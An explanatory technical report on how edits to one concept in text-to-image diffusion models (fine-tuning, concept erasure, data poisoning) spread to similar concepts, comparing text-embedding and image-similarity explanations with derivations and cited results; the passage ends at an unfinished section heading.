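# How similarity between concepts spreads the effects of fine-tuning in text-to-image diffusion models

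## How a prompt steers an image model, and how an edit to one concept can change another

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image are well-known examples. Anyone with a copy of such a model can fine-tune it, which means training it further, often on a handful of new images, so that it draws a particular concept differently. A concept here is anything a prompt can name and a model can draw, such as an object, a person or an art style.

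Fine-tuning a model on one concept often changes its images of other concepts too. In *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a few pictures of a moongate, a circular gate. When they then prompted it for a photo of a moon, the model produced something like a moongate. Papers call this bleed-through, a side effect or a ripple effect. This report uses "spread" for any change in the images for a concept that the fine-tuning did not target.

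### From noise to image

Stable Diffusion follows a design from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Pixels are expensive to work with, so an autoencoder first compresses each training image into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent, from which a decoder can rebuild the picture. Training mixes random noise into the latent of a captioned image. A second network, the denoiser, then has to predict that noise from the noisy latent and the caption, and its weights move so as to shrink the squared error:

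L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

Here ε is the noise, z_t the latent at noise level t, y the caption, τ the text encoder, and ε_θ the denoiser with its weights θ. Generation starts from a latent of pure noise. At each step, the denoiser estimates the noise and the program removes some of it. After perhaps a few dozen steps, the decoder turns the latent into pixels. By using the same prompt and starting noise before and after an edit to the model, a researcher can compare the two pictures directly.

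The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a vector, called an embedding, for each. In Stable Diffusion, the encoder is typically the text half of CLIP, a network trained to give captions and the images they describe similar embeddings (*Attend-and-Excite*, 2023). Podell, English and colleagues added a second text encoder in *SDXL* (2023). Qwen-Image-2.0 takes its embeddings from Qwen3-VL, a large vision-language model whose weights stay frozen, according to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026).

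Cross-attention is where the denoiser reads the embeddings. Each such layer has three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V:

Q = W_Q φ(z_t), K = W_K τ(y), V = W_V τ(y)

output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

In this formula, φ(z_t) is the network's description of the half-formed image and d is the length of a key vector. Every patch of the image produces a query, and every token produces a key and a value. The layer scores each query against all the keys, the softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the patch receives the weighted average of the values. A patch where a dog's head is forming matches the key for "dog" strongly, so it receives mostly the value for "dog". Roughly, a word's key determines where in the image it acts, and its value determines what it contributes there. The prompt enters the denoiser only through W_K and W_V, which are the same for every prompt, so neither matrix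 has a separate part for "dog" that could be changed on its own.

In newer models such as FLUX and its relatives, text and image tokens sit in one sequence and attend to each other in both directions (Li, Yang and colleagues, *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, 2026). These models have no separate cross-attention layer, so older weight edits do not transfer directly, although *EraseAnything++* (2026) still shows a linear relation between text embeddings and attention maps in FLUX. Keys and values seem to keep their separate roles there too. In *Uni-AdaVD* (2026), swapping the value vectors between two prompts turned a cat into a dog, while swapping the keys did little. Z-Image is a harder case because its text and image tokens share a single stream. In tests reported in *Z-Erase* (2026), fine-tuning methods designed for Stable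 Diffusion or FLUX made its image generation collapse. Much of the evidence on spread comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.1 and may not carry over unchanged to newer models.

### Near and far

Two measures of closeness between vectors a and b recur in this literature. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). It ranges from −1 to 1, and 1 means the vectors point the same way. L2 distance is the straight-line distance between them, ‖a − b‖.

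Suppose the embedding of "cup" is (3, 4), that of "wine glass" is (4, 3) and that of "bicycle" is (4, −3). Each has length 5. Cup and wine glass have a cosine similarity of (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 and an L2 distance of √2, or about 1.4. Cup and bicycle have a cosine similarity of (12 − 12)/25 = 0 and an L2 distance of about 7.1. The two measures always rank pairs in the same order when all the vectors have the same length, but they can disagree otherwise. For example, if "mug" is at (6, 8), its cosine similarity with "cup" is 1 and its L2 distance from "cup" is 5, so mug is closer to cup than wine glass is by cosine similarity, but farther away by L2 distance.

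Researchers apply these measures to the text embeddings of two prompts, or to embeddings of the images a model generates from them. Some instead rely on human categories, such as dog breeds. "Conceptual similarity" can mean any of these, and concepts that are similar in one sense may not be similar in another. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), for instance, warns that erasing a concept using reference images can also suppress unrelated concepts that share only its shape or pose.

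### What an edit moves

Full fine-tuning continues the original training on new image and caption pairs and can change every weight in the denoiser. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) produced its most faithful likenesses of a subject this way. Kumari and colleagues measured each layer's change relative to the size of its original weights. They found that the cross-attention layers, which hold only 5% of the parameters, changed much more than the rest. They therefore trained only W_K and W_V, along with a new word vector when the subject needed a name. This taught the model the moongate but also made its images of the moon worse.

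A cheaper route is low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models, and people now use it widely on image models. It leaves the original matrix W₀ alone, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product:

W = W₀ + BA

For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 4, training adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of a million. B starts at zero, so the model begins unchanged. The user chooses which matrices get an adapter; Hu and colleagues put theirs on the attention matrices. Training can affect other concepts even though the original weights are frozen, because every prompt passes through the sum W₀ + BA, and a low-rank change can still alter the output for many inputs.

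Closed-form edits involve no training at all. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, solve an equation for new versions of W_K and W_V and touch nothing else. An earlier method, TIME, shows the principle most simply. It looks for a matrix W that sends the embedding c of the edited concept to a new output v*, with a penalty of strength λ for straying from the old matrix:

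minimise ‖Wc − v*‖² + λ‖W − W_old‖²

For a single edited embedding, the solution changes the output for any other embedding x by

(c·x)/(c·c + λ) × (v* − W_old c)

The bracket on the right is the change the editor wanted for c. Every other embedding gets a share of that change in proportion to its dot product with c. In the toy example, an edit to "cup" shifts "wine glass" by 24/25 as much as it shifts "cup" itself, and does not shift "bicycle". Gandikota and colleagues describe the practical risk that an edit to make the model draw doctors as women may also make it draw teachers as women. Their method replaces the general penalty with a list of concepts whose outputs should stay the same. This helps the concepts on the list, but someone has to choose which ones to include.

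Text-encoder tuning changes τ and leaves the denoiser unchanged. *HiRM*, the method in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), alters only the CLIP text encoder. The altered encoder still suppressed the target concept when used in FLUX without further training. Because the denoiser is unchanged, this kind of edit can affect other prompts only if it changes their embeddings.

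### Where spread shows up, and how to measure it

In customisation, a user teaches a model one particular subject, such as the family dog, from three to five photographs labelled with a rare string of letters as its name. The effect can spread to the plain word "dog", so that it starts to produce that one dog, which Ruiz and colleagues call language drift.

Concept erasure changes a model so that it no longer draws a chosen concept. Developers commonly do this by training the model's output for that concept to match its output for something neutral, such as an empty prompt. The effect spreads when the model also loses other concepts. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) mapped this loss for pairs of concepts, one erased and the other affected.

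In data poisoning, an attacker adds misleading image-text pairs to the training data so that a harmless prompt produces an image the attacker chose. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* that the planted image also appeared for prompts outside the poisoned set, which makes the attack easier to notice.

The most direct way to measure how an edit to one concept affects another is to generate many images of the second concept and check how often a classifier recognises it. Bui and colleagues made 500 images for each of 25 concepts, before and after an erasure, and counted how often the correct label was among the classifier's top five guesses. A drop in this score measures the damage. When they erased "English springer", a breed of spaniel, its score fell to zero and the scores of related breeds also fell, while most other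 concepts held steady. "Bell cote" and "oboe" were exceptions. The classifier recognised them in only about 60% of the original model's images, and their scores fell whichever concept the team erased. A fall in accuracy therefore does not by itself show that a concept is close to the erased one, because the original model may already have generated that concept unreliably.

Classifiers also miss changes that leave the object recognisable. If a model draws the same dog every time, a classifier still labels each picture as a dog. Image-embedding similarity can detect this. An image encoder turns each picture into a vector, and researchers average the cosine similarities between two sets of pictures. Wu and colleagues compare what a prompt now produces with the planted image. Ruiz and colleagues compare generated members of a class with photographs of the one subject, so a high score means the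 class has collapsed towards that subject. The score was 0.664 after ordinary fine-tuning of Imagen, a Google model, and 0.493 when they also trained the model on its own earlier pictures of the class. They preferred the encoder DINO to CLIP, because CLIP's training doesn't push it to distinguish, say, two different yellow clocks.

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real photographs. A classifier network reduces each image to a list of features, and FID measures how much the two sets differ in the mean and covariance of those features, so a lower score is better. Wu and colleagues compute it on 2,000 captions from MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs.

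FID is a poor measure of how much an edit affects other concepts. Gandikota and colleagues report that erasing 100 artists from Stable Diffusion raised its FID only from 14.49 to 15.09. But LPIPS, a perceptual distance between the pictures that the old and new models make from the same prompt and noise, rose from 0.05 with one artist erased to 0.30 with 100. FID jumped only at 500 artists, to 72.40. Neighbours of the edited concept (concepts close to it but distinct, as "wine glass" is to "cup") make up a small part of any general set of captions, so a model could lose several of them without much effect on its FID.

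### Wanted and unwanted generalisation

These numbers don't measure whether a change was wanted. A developer who erases "dog" needs the edit to affect "a photo of a dog" and "hound" too, or the concept is hardly erased, but would like to keep "wolf". The edit therefore has to generalise, and the difficulty is limiting it to the right concepts. The right concepts also depend on the purpose of the edit. An owner who has taught a model to draw the family dog wants the plain word "dog" to work exactly as it did before.

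Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) built a test around this distinction in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. Their erase set for "car" holds "car" and its variants, such as "red car" or "small wooden car". Their preserve set holds everything else, including "bus" and "truck". They ran six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion with 5,056 prompts and used a classifier to check whether each named object appeared. Before any edit, it appeared about 92% of the time in both sets. An ideal method would lower that rate to zero in the erase set and leave it unchanged in the preserve set. Gandikota and colleagues' closed-form method lowered it to 30% in the erase set, but also to 67% in the preserve set. With RECE, which erased the most of the six, the rates were 23% and 58%. ESD, which fine-tunes the model, did worse than both methods on each set, at 33% and 54%.

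If "wolf" is closer to "dog" than "hound" is, an edit to "dog" that spreads by distance alone cannot change "hound" without also changing "wolf". Whether "wolf" is closer depends on where one measures distance, and the proposed explanations of spread differ on this. According to one, an edit affects prompts whose text embeddings are close to that of the edited prompt, because the same matrices process them all. According to another, closeness depends on what the model draws and associates, so concepts that look alike or tend to occur together change together even when their prompts are not similar. According to the third, similarity between prompts is secondary, and an edit damages whichever concepts depend on the weights that training changed.

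## The case that closeness in the text encoder sets how far an edit spreads

W_K and W_V process every prompt, so any change that training makes to them for "dog" also acts on "hound", "wolf" and "bicycle". These prompts differ only in their input vectors. If the vectors for "hound" and "dog" are nearly the same, their outputs must be nearly the same too, both before and after the edit. Most of the case for the text encoder is linear algebra like this, so it is hard to dismiss.

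Let D be the change to one of these matrices, whether it comes from full fine-tuning, a low-rank adapter or a closed-form edit. The matrix's output for an embedding k then shifts by Dk and its output for another embedding k′ by Dk′, so the two shifts differ by D(k − k′). The length of that difference is at most ‖D‖ × ‖k − k′‖, where ‖D‖ is the largest factor by which D can stretch a vector. So if an edit of moderate size moves the output for "dog" a long way, it must also move the output for any prompt with almost the same embedding.

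This bound doesn't guarantee that an edit affects distant prompts less, since a matrix D could move "dog" and "bicycle" by the same amount without violating it. Whether spread fades with distance depends on how the edit produces D. One step of plain gradient descent on a prompt with a single token, whose embedding is k, changes the matrix by −η g kᵀ, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The layer's output for another embedding k′ then shifts by −η (k·k′) g. This shift is proportional to the dot product of k and k′, so it is zero when the two embeddings are at right angles.

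In practice, prompts have many tokens and training takes many steps, so the total change is a sum of many such terms, each weighted by a dot product with an embedding from the training prompts. Optimisers such as Adam weaken the proportionality further by rescaling the step for each weight separately. Closed-form edits avoid these complications, so one can calculate exactly how far they move each concept.

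### An exact answer for one edited concept

The penalty in TIME, described in the previous section, is the same in every direction. The objective that Gandikota and colleagues use allows a more general one. With a single edited concept, it takes this form:

minimise ‖W′k − v‖² + tr((W′ − W) M (W′ − W)ᵀ)

Here k is the text embedding of the edited concept (not one of the keys that W_K produces), v is the new output the editor wants for it, and W and W′ are the old and new matrices. The trace, tr, sums the diagonal entries of a square matrix. The second term penalizes all other changes, and the positive-definite matrix M sets the size of the penalty in each direction of the embedding space.

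Write D for W′ − W, and r for v − Wk, the shift that the editor wants. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives

(Dk − r)kᵀ + DM = 0, so D = (r − Dk) kᵀM⁻¹

The bracket r − Dk is the part of the wanted shift that the edit fails to deliver. Call it u. Applying D to k gives Dk = u (kᵀM⁻¹k), and since u = r − Dk, it follows that u = r / (1 + kᵀM⁻¹k). Any other embedding k′ therefore shifts by

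Dk′ = r (kᵀM⁻¹k′) / (1 + kᵀM⁻¹k)

Every concept moves along the same vector r, and only the fraction differs. That fraction depends on the two text embeddings and on M, not on what either concept looks like.

Suppose all the embeddings have length 1 and M is 0.25 times the identity matrix I. Then M⁻¹ is 4I, and the fraction is 4 × cosine / 5, or 0.8 times the cosine similarity. The edited concept has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself, so it moves 80% of the way to its new output. A concept whose cosine similarity to it is 0.9 shifts by 0.72r, one at 0.6 by 0.48r, and one at 0.1 by 0.08r.

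A stronger penalty does not make this edit more selective. With M = I, the target shifts by 0.50 of r and the concept at cosine 0.9 shifts by 0.45 of r, so the neighbour still shifts nine tenths as far as the target. Only the visible result can become more selective, because a small shift in a layer's output may not change the picture.

Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) illustrate the trade-off with generated images in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Their method, TIME, is the edit in which M is λ times the identity. At low λ, an edit that put cows on a beach also put goats there. At higher λ, the goats were no longer on a beach, but neither were cows in paintings.

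They measured this with 104 edits on Stable Diffusion 1.4. One edit made "a dog" behave like "a green dog". They checked five related prompts that should also change, such as "a puppy" and "a bulldog", and five neighbours that should not, such as "a cat" and "a wolf". They used CLIP to judge 24 images per prompt. The share of images with the wanted attribute rose from about 10% to 88.1% for the edited prompts and from about 12% to 69.0% for the related ones. For the neighbours, the share of correct images fell from 90.1% to 68.3%. This damage did not show up in FID either, which improved slightly from 12.67 to 12.10.

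The related prompts changed far more than the neighbours did, as expected from the formula if their embeddings are closer to the edited one. Some of this difference is easy to achieve, because the related prompts for "a dog" include "an angry dog" and "a pixel art of a dog", which contain the edited word. Orgad and colleagues also sorted the prompts by meaning and did not measure text distance, so the result fits the view but does not test it closely.

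### The penalty decides what counts as close

Cosine similarity is the right measure in the worked example only because M weights all directions equally and all the vectors have the same length. When the lengths differ, the dot product determines how far each concept shifts. In the toy example from the previous section, "cup" is at (3, 4), "wine glass" at (4, 3) and "mug" at (6, 8). With M = 0.25 I, an edit to "cup" shifts "cup" by 0.99 of r, "wine glass" by 0.95 and "mug" by 1.98. "Mug" is farther from "cup" than "wine glass" is by L2 distance, yet it shifts twice as far as "cup" itself.

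The choice of M matters more. The embeddings (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9 because they share a large component, although the parts that distinguish them are at right angles. With M = 0.25 I, an edit to the first concept shifts it by 0.98 of r and the second by 0.88 of r. If the text encoder stays the same but the penalty on the shared first axis is raised to 9, with the other two left at 0.25, the edit still shifts the first concept by 0.83 of r but the second by only 0.17 of r.

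In practice, M comes from the concepts that the editor wants to protect. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, write the objective of Gandikota and colleagues with separate weights for the preserve list and the general penalty, which amounts to

M = λ₁ Σ cⱼcⱼᵀ + λ₂ I

where the sum runs over the embeddings cⱼ on the preserve list. A direction that many preserved concepts share becomes expensive to use, so the edit relies on whatever sets the target apart from them. MEMIT, an editing method for language models, takes this further by building its penalty from a very broad collection of inputs.

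Tewel, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization*, derived much the same formula for teaching a model to draw a user's own belongings. Their update has to reach its target exactly, so the 1 in the denominator disappears, and a fixed matrix C replaces M. They point out that the update also changes any word whose encoding has a component aligned with the edited one. This includes other words in the same prompt, because the text encoder mixes information between words before they reach cross-attention. In "a dog on a sofa", for example, the embedding for "sofa" contains some information about the dog.

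If the formula describes real models, then protecting a list of concepts should also help protect unlisted concepts whose embeddings point in similar directions. Gandikota and colleagues found something like this when they erased ten artists. Interference with 100 other artists, who were neither erased nor on the preserve list, nearly vanished once the list held about 500 artists. The unlisted artists presumably benefited because their embeddings have something in common with those of the listed artists.

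Gandikota and colleagues used several methods to even out the gender split in generated images of 35 professions. They scored each profession from 0 (an even split of men and women) to 1 (all one gender). On average, TIME lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.44, and TIME with a preservation term lowered it to 0.31. But "counselor", which started almost even at 0.06, rose to 0.74 under TIME without the preservation term. Gandikota and colleagues attribute TIME's weaker results to interference between the edited professions, though for any single profession, overcorrecting its own bias could produce the same result.

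Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) apply the same idea to the value vectors in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*. They erase along a direction that gives less weight to whatever the target shares with the concepts they want to keep. When they erased Snoopy this way, the FID for Mickey Mouse was 4.43, compared with 5.72 for an edit along the raw target direction.

For a given penalty, closeness in the text encoder sets how far an edit spreads, but a different penalty can change which concepts count as close. With a general penalty and no preserve list, spread roughly follows the similarity between embeddings.

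At the other end of the scale, where objects have little to do with each other, erasing one did no measurable harm to the others. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten classes one at a time, including a church, a parachute and a French horn, without a preserve list. A classifier's accuracy on the classes they had not erased averaged 79.8%, compared with 78.2% for the original model.

### Nightshade's distance experiment

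The most detailed measurement of how spread varies with text distance comes from *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), a data-poisoning study meant to give artists a way to discourage companies from training on their work without permission. It tested how few misleading samples it takes to make a model draw the wrong thing for a common word, such as a cat when the prompt asks for a dog.

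For the distance experiment, they used SD-XL, a pretrained model that already generates these concepts well. They continued its training on clean image-text pairs from LAION-5B, a large public collection, mixed with 100, 200 or 300 poison samples aimed at one concept. (The number of clean pairs is 100,000 in the main text and 50,000 in the appendix.) Across the study, they targeted 91 everyday objects and 30 art styles. In their standard evaluation, they generated 1,000 images per concept from different random seeds and used a CLIP classifier to identify what each one showed. An image counted as a failure if the classifier's label didn't match the concept in the prompt. Clean models failed less than 8% of the time.

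Shan and colleagues then grouped some 2,000 concepts by the L2 distance between their text embeddings and that of the poisoned concept. These are the average failure rates:

| L2 distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | 100 samples | 200 samples | 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the poisoned concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
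| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Beyond 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The failure rate falls with distance in every column, and the paper's discussion describes the same trend, although the original caption reverses the direction. Beyond a distance of 9, where about 96% of the concepts lie, the failure rate is no higher than a clean model's. The damage is severe for around 18 concepts and moderate for about 52 more.

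The effect of adding more poison also fits the formula fairly well. Pushing the target further should shift every other concept proportionally more, so a concept with almost no share in the edit should barely move. Increasing the number of poison samples from 100 to 300 raised the failure rate from 22% to 55% for concepts at distances of 6 to 9 from the target, but only from 5% to 6% for those farther away. Failure rates for closer concepts were already high and had less room to rise.

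One can also loosely compare the shape of the decline. For embeddings of equal length n, the dot product of two vectors at distance d is n² − d²/2. With a uniform penalty, a concept's shift as a share of the target's is therefore 1 − d²/(2n²), which falls slowly at first and then faster as d grows. The failure rates with 100 samples behave similarly, falling from 85% to 69% over the first three rows and then dropping to 22%. This is weak evidence, because a classifier gives a single label even to a picture halfway between a dog and a cat, so it also turns gradual changes into abrupt ones.

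Two other results from the same study suggest that the influence runs in both directions, with clean images of related concepts, such as hounds, helping a model retain "dog". When Shan and colleagues trained a model from scratch, the number of poison samples needed for a successful attack rose in proportion to the amount of clean data related to the target, including data for its synonyms. Across 15 objects, vulnerability depended more closely on how many training images had captions near the target in embedding space than on how many had captions containing the word itself.

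### Where the argument runs out

The derivation covers a single linear layer. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, each containing a softmax and followed by many other operations, and the denoiser runs through all of them at every step. The formula determines how far each matrix's output moves, but that is not enough to determine how the image changes.

Novello and Tonello found that closed-form edits that worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were much weaker on SDXL, where the key and value matrices hold 340 million parameters instead of 19 million. After the method of Gandikota and colleagues was used to try to erase Van Gogh's style from SDXL, a CLIP classifier still detected the style in 86% of the images. They suggest that the larger model spreads each concept over many redundant weights. If a shift aimed directly at Van Gogh can have so little effect on the images, the smaller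 shifts that reach other painters may well have even less.

Results from Novello and Tonello's own method, SPACE, are harder to explain with the text encoder view. SPACE adds a penalty that drives most of the weights in W_K and W_V to zero. When they used it to erase Van Gogh, recognition of Van Gogh fell from 100% to 72%, but recognition of Picasso fell further, from 100% to 58%. When they erased Van Gogh and Monet together, recognition of Picasso was 92%. The distance between the prompts "Van Gogh" and "Picasso" was the same in both runs, so something about the edit must have caused the difference. It could be the strength of the sparsity penalty, which they set separately for each experiment.

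Training other parts of the network also harms concepts the edit was not meant to change. In the test with churches, parachutes and French horns, Gandikota and colleagues also tried ESD-u, a fine-tuning method that changes the denoiser's weights outside cross-attention. Accuracy on the classes it was not erasing fell from the original 78.2% to 63.2%. The closed-form edit used the same text encoder and left those classes unharmed. The text encoder's geometry can explain which concepts an edit to W_K and W_V will affect, but it explains much less about edits made elsewhere.

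Another weakness of Nightshade's experiment is that it did not vary text distance while holding everything else fixed. A husky is close to a dog in the text encoder, but it also looks like a dog, appears in similar photographs and often has the word "dog" in its caption. Any of these could produce the decline in the table. Separating them would require pairs of concepts that are close in the text encoder but look quite different, or the reverse.

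The distance bands also mix prompts that ought to change with prompts that ought not to. Shan and colleagues treat two concepts as semantically related if their distance is under 4.8, a threshold they took from measured distances between synonyms. This threshold falls in the middle of the band from 3 to 6. Their examples of concepts near "dog" include "canine" and "hound", but also "puppy" and "husky", and elsewhere they list "wolf" as related. The 69% failure rate in that band could therefore combine synonyms that nearly always failed with neighbours that failed about half the time, or both groups could have failed at about the same rate. The difference matters a lot to someone trying to erase "dog" and keep "wolf".

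It is also unclear how much of the overlap between concepts begins in the text encoder. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) measured overlap for ten concepts in SDXL, both in the CLIP text embeddings and in the denoiser's activations. They scored each concept by the share of its samples that were no farther from some neighbouring concept's sample than the concept's own typical spread. In the text embeddings, every concept except "castle" overlapped completely with its neighbours. In the denoiser, "horse" scored 0.72, "car" 0.68 and "dog" 0.60, while the other seven, including "pony" and "cat", scored zero. Since almost all the concepts overlapped in the text embeddings, that overlap cannot explain why only these three also overlapped in the denoiser.

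FLUX gave the opposite result. Wang and colleagues found no overlap in its T5 text encoder for any of their five targets, at any of the four layers they checked. But when they erased "dog" from FLUX with ESD, the score for neighbouring concepts fell to 35.6, from 100 in the unedited model, while the score for unrelated concepts was 96.9. Erasing "cat" and "castle" produced the same pattern. They conclude that entanglement in the denoiser doesn't have to come from overlap in the text encoder. They call the comparison descriptive because it covers different model families and the two kinds of features needed different averaging.

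This finding probably weakens the text encoder view less than it first appears to. In T5, the nearest concept to "dog" was still "puppy", and the nearest to "castle" was still "palace". They scored zero because they lay beyond Wang and colleagues' cut-off for counting as a neighbour. The formula has no such cut-off, so two concepts can affect each other whenever the product kᵀM⁻¹k′ is nonzero, even if their samples lie in entirely separate regions. The derivation also assumes separate cross-attention layers, which FLUX lacks.

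Pairs of prompts that are far apart in the text encoder but still affect each other are harder to reconcile with the idea that closeness determines how far an edit spreads. Shan and colleagues describe "a dragon" and "fantasy art" as such a pair, since one names a creature and the other a genre. Poisoning "fantasy art" changed the model's images of dragons and its paintings in the style of the fantasy artist Michael Whelan.

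## The case that closeness lies in what the model draws and associates

The phrases "fantasy art" and "a painting by Michael Whelan" share no significant words, but they describe much the same kind of picture. Poisoning one spoiled the model's images of the other, as we would expect if edits spread between concepts that the model draws alike or has learned to associate.

Shan and colleagues tested this kind of link on a larger scale with 195 artists and 28 art styles. They poisoned each style, then asked for paintings by artists known for it without naming the style. After poisoning "cubism", for example, they prompted the model for "a painting by Picasso". They used one model that they had trained from scratch and three pretrained ones. These are the failure rates for prompts that named only the artist:

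| Model | 100 samples | 200 samples | 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model trained from scratch | 80% | 91% | 96% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 81% | 94% | 97% |
| SD-XL | 77% | 92% | 99% |
| DeepFloyd | 80% | 96% | 99% |

At 200 samples, the artists' names failed about as often as the poisoned styles. In the distance experiment on SD-XL, only concepts within an L2 distance of 3 from the target failed this often. So either the artists' names lie very close to their styles in the text encoder, or something other than text distance spread the damage.

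Shan and colleagues favour the view that closeness lies in what the model draws and associates. Their SD-XL images show that training on misleading samples for "fantasy art" did not damage Van Gogh's style. However, they give no text distances for the artist prompts. CLIP was trained to match text with images, so it may well place "Picasso" near "cubism" because the two go with similar pictures. The captions of the misleading samples came from a collection of real ones, so some may also have included artists' names. In that case, the training acted on those names directly.

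### Measuring similarity on generated images

Wu and colleagues looked for the cause of spread in the images a model generates. They compared the pictures that the unedited model makes from two prompts, rather than the prompts' text embeddings. They reasoned that the pictures show which differences between the two concepts the model has captured. Their study first appeared in 2023, and a revised version was published at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025.

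For each prompt, they generate 100 images with the original model and embed each one with BLIP, a model trained on images and text. The conceptual similarity of prompts p and q is the average cosine similarity over all 10,000 pairs of images:

S(p, q) = (1/100²) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the embedding of the i-th image for p, and bⱼ is the embedding of the j-th image for q. They repeat the whole process five times and average the results.

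This score also depends on how varied the pictures of each concept are. If every embedding is scaled to length 1, and ā and b̄ are the averages of the scaled embeddings for the two prompts, then the formula simplifies to

S(p, q) = ā·b̄ = ‖ā‖ ‖b̄‖ cos(ā, b̄)

A concept that the model draws in many different ways gets a lower score with every other concept, because the more its pictures differ from each other, the shorter its average vector. Suppose ā has length 0.9, b̄ has length 0.8 and the cosine between them is 0.9. The score is about 0.65. If the model drew the second concept more uniformly, so that b̄ had length 0.9, the score would rise to 0.73 even though the two averages pointed in the same directions.

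Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, use a very similar measure that largely avoids this problem. They average the image embeddings for each concept and take the cosine between the two averages, so the lengths cancel out. They use it to choose which neighbours to protect during an erasure. To erase the golden retriever, for example, they find the breeds whose generated pictures are most similar to the golden retriever's and penalise changes to how the model draws those breeds.

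Thakral and colleagues report that their method retained related concepts at least 12% better than earlier methods. This shows that image similarity is useful for choosing neighbours, but some of the gain may also come from the method's own combination of training losses. In support, they also offer a theorem that, under certain conditions, a nearest-neighbour classifier on image features approaches a naive Bayes classifier, a standard statistical method. The theorem is about recognising what an image shows, and it doesn't predict which concepts an edit will damage.

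### The experiment with cats, dogs, trucks and airplanes

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 so that a prompt for a cat produced an unrelated, unwanted picture. In separate runs, they did the same for a dog. They used four different unwanted pictures, and after each run they prompted the model for a cat, a dog, a truck and an airplane. To measure how far the effect had spread, they generated 100 images per prompt and averaged their BLIP similarity to the unwanted picture.

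In every case, the more similar a concept was to the edited one, the more the edit affected it. Editing "cat", for example, affected "dog" the most of the other three concepts. The same pattern appeared in a further test with five other concepts, including a cartoon cat and a cartoon truck.

The edit also affected concepts that people would consider unrelated. Prompts for trucks and airplanes produced pictures resembling the unwanted one, even though "truck" had the lowest similarity to "cat" of any concept tested. Its score was still 60.49%, which Wu and colleagues take to explain why the edit affected every concept. In their view, a cat and a truck look dissimilar to a person but still have a good deal in common in the model's images.

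The damage could extend well beyond these four concepts. In the worst case, an edit to "cat" raised FID on general captions from 40.404 to 91.853. Wu and colleagues also found that corrective training on a concept close to the edited one repaired other concepts too, but training on a distant one did not.

They conclude from these results that conceptual similarity is the root cause of the spread. In the abstract of the revised version, they more cautiously call it "an important contributing factor".

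### How much the ordering proves

The weaker wording fits the evidence better. Each edit leaves only three concepts to rank, since the edited one always comes first. Three concepts can fall in six orders, so a measure with no predictive value would get the order right one time in six. Repeating the test with four unwanted pictures and a second edited concept makes luck a less likely explanation, but the runs reuse the same few concepts, so they are not independent.

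Almost any measure of similarity would also put "dog" closest to "cat". Only the comparison of "airplane" with "truck" could distinguish one measure from another, and text embeddings might rank those two the same way. Wu and colleagues don't report the text distances between their prompts. Their results are consistent with image similarity as the cause, but don't favor it over text similarity.

The floor of 60.49% is also hard to interpret. Image encoders can give any two photographs fairly similar embeddings because both are photographs. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and includes the same fixed component of length 0.77. Two images with nothing else in common would then have a cosine similarity of 0.77², or about 0.59. A score of 60% between cats and trucks could therefore come from many shared features in how the model draws them, or almost entirely from the component that all embeddings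 share. To tell which, one would need to know how low the score gets for pictures that are as different as possible.

The measure of spread has a similar problem. The paper's text gives no score for the original model, so it isn't clear how much the pictures of each concept resembled the unwanted concept before the edit. If ordinary pictures of cats and dogs already resembled it more than pictures of trucks did, part of the ordering existed before the edit. That wouldn't account for the spread itself, which is clearly visible in the sample images.

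The unwanted picture that the model learned to produce must also have had a large effect on the overall damage. The edited concept was "cat" in all four cases, but FID rose above 90 with one picture and stayed below 50 with the other three. Wu and colleagues' similarity measure doesn't account for this effect, because they measured similarity on the original model, so the similarity between "cat" and everything else was the same each time.

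The damage to trucks also seems to conflict with Nightshade's distance experiment, in which distant concepts were unharmed. This may be because Shan and colleagues included clean images in the training data, which would have helped the model retain unrelated concepts, while Wu and colleagues used none in their basic experiment.

### Why similar pictures might change together

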